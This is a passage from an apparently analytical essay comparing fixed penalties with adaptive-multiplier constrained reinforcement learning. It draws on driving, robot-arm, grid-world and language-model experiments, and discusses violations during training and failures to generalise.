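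A constrained method can fail even when its objective is right. When Girgis and colleagues standardised the weighted sum in the constrained version, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the task reward fell almost to zero. The car stayed below the 99% target throughout training, although its progress kept improving for much of that time. The version with separate standardisation did reach the target during training, but a designer who saw only the final policy of the other version might conclude that the target was impossible to meet.

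A small mathematical problem from Ramirez and colleagues shows both failures. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.52, where sin x equals the limit of 0.5. With a fixed penalty c, the optimiser instead minimises cos x + c · sin x. For any c below 1 the answer is x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 it is x = 0, which is overcautious. The damaged building example has the same problem, but here the choice is continuous. The error comes from the objective, since even a perfect optimiser returns the wrong answer.

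The usual multiplier update doesn't solve the problem either. For any fixed multiplier, x moves towards one of the two ends, so the procedure never settles. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. If x drifts slightly above 0.52, the weight on the constraint rises at once and pushes x back. With enough damping, the method found the solution for all eight limits they tested. The usual update had the same constraint, so it failed because of the optimisation method.

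*Position* argues that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size in constrained training only worsens the solution. This is a good reason to state the limit explicitly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will meet it. According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), training with adaptive multipliers converges under Slater-type conditions, which require some policy to meet the limits with a margin. Ishihara and colleagues' limit of zero on falls leaves no such margin. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that training with neural networks may also oscillate or diverge.

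### A fixed penalty that did about as well

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The arm has to complete tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate without touching an obstacle. To avoid real collisions, the model practises in a simulation, in which a second network predicts video of what would happen and a third estimates the probability of contact at each step. The safety cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit on this cost is 0.2.

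The paper argues that a fixed penalty is sensitive to its weight and doesn't enforce a limit. It tests this on one task by holding the weight at 0.3 instead of adapting it. In the same task, it also varies the starting value of the adaptive weight:

| Weight on safety cost | Task success | Success without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 68% | 46% |
| Adaptive, starting at 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
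| Adaptive, starting at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| Adaptive, starting at 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| Adaptive, starting at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

With the same starting weight, the adaptive version had 2 percentage points more collision-free successes than the fixed one and 8 points fewer successes overall. Even if each figure came from 100 runs, the standard error of each difference would be about 7 points, so neither is strong evidence that the two versions differ. The fixed penalty did produce more successes that involved a collision, in 22% of runs compared with 12% for the adaptive version.

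The penalty weight's starting value made a much larger difference than adapting the weight did. *SafeDojo* explains that training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the starting value to stop mattering. At the checkpoint the paper selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101. With the paper's step size of 0.05, each update would change the weight by 0.05 × (0.101 − 0.2), or about −0.005. At that rate, a weight of 0.3 would still be about 0.2 after 20 updates.

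The budget wasn't binding at that point either, since the predicted cost was only about half of it. With longer training, the weight would have kept falling until the cost rose to 0.2 or the weight reached zero. The adaptive version behaved much like a penalty whose size was picked by hand, and 0.2 was chosen after the results in the table were known. The paper reports no run with the weight fixed at 0.2, the obvious comparison for its best result.

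The main results in *SafeDojo* don't settle whether explicit constraints work better than fixed penalties, because none of the methods compared used a tuned fixed penalty. Across 16 tasks with obstacles near the target object, *SafeDojo* completed 53.25% of runs without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. But SafeVLA also uses a constraint. The remaining methods copied collision-free demonstrations, trained on task reward alone, or filtered the robot's actions. All methods had the same number of policy updates. In a second set of tasks, with obstacles elsewhere along the path, *SafeDojo* led SafeVLA by only 49.62% to 49.5%.

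### Accidents during training and failures afterwards

Comparing only final policies leaves out the violations that occurred during training. Dalal and colleagues ran a test episode after every training episode and added up the violations, so their counts cover the whole learning process. The safety layer had a count of zero, but this excludes the episodes of random movement used to train its network, and those episodes could end in a violation. Someone would have to supply those data in a real plant.

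*SafeDojo* needed 750 simulated runs with collisions for each group of four tasks, and policy training added no more. One of the SafeVLA models went through 4,282 unsafe runs. *SafeDojo* needed far fewer because its policy trains inside a predicted video, a technique that a method with a fixed penalty could also use.

An adaptive multiplier gives the agent little protection early in training. If the multiplier starts at zero, as in Ishihara and colleagues' experiment, the robot has to break a limit before the weight on that limit rises. A large fixed penalty applies from the first step, but the agent still has to have some accidents before it learns to avoid them.

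A system that meets its limits during training may violate them afterwards. Girgis and colleagues' best constrained driver missed all three of its 99% targets on the test scenes in the table. On synthetic scenes where the car started from a bad position or heading, it avoided at-fault collisions in only 85% of cases and stayed on the drivable area in 83%.

The same thing happened with language models trained on school mathematics problems. The reward was for short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. GDPO, the comparison method in the last column, also standardises its signals separately but does not use adaptive multipliers.

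| Model size (parameters) | Required correctness | Constrained GRPO on new problems | GDPO on new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% |

All three constrained models met their limits on the training problems but not on new ones. They still answered correctly more often than the models trained with GDPO. The largest GDPO model wrote answers about half as long as its constrained counterpart's, so its training had sacrificed correctness for brevity. Different weights might have prevented that.

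None of these signals measures harm. Girgis and colleagues mention earlier work by Dai and others, who trained language models to be as helpful as possible while keeping a safety cost within a limit. Testing whether a tuned penalty could match that method would require reporting both helpfulness and harm across a range of penalty weights. The mathematics experiment shows only that an explicit limit can stop a model from sacrificing one quality for another that is easier to improve.

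### What the agents could see

In Dalal and colleagues' ball tasks, the agent received a noisy estimate of the target's position but knew its own position and velocity exactly. It could therefore always tell how close it was to a violation, and the uncertainty affected only its reward.

In the lava grid, the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, so it can miss information that matters for safety. Its network has no memory, so it can't form a belief from what it saw earlier. If it walks past lava and then turns back, it has to see the lava again to avoid it. Some of its collisions with lava may come from this lack of memory, and neither a better penalty nor a better constraint would prevent those.

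The driving model and the robot arm rely on cameras, which can also miss things. But their constraints, like those in the lava grid, limit an average over runs. Dalal and colleagues constrain every state the agent visits, but their agent can observe everything relevant to safety. The cup example requires a constraint on what the agent believes after each observation, and none of the experiments imposes one.

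In the cup example, better training would not make an agent meet the requirement under a penalty or a limit on the average. An agent that has practised too little may confuse the two hands and sometimes use the right hand, which happens to satisfy the requirement. With more practice, it would learn that the left hand succeeds more often and use it every time.
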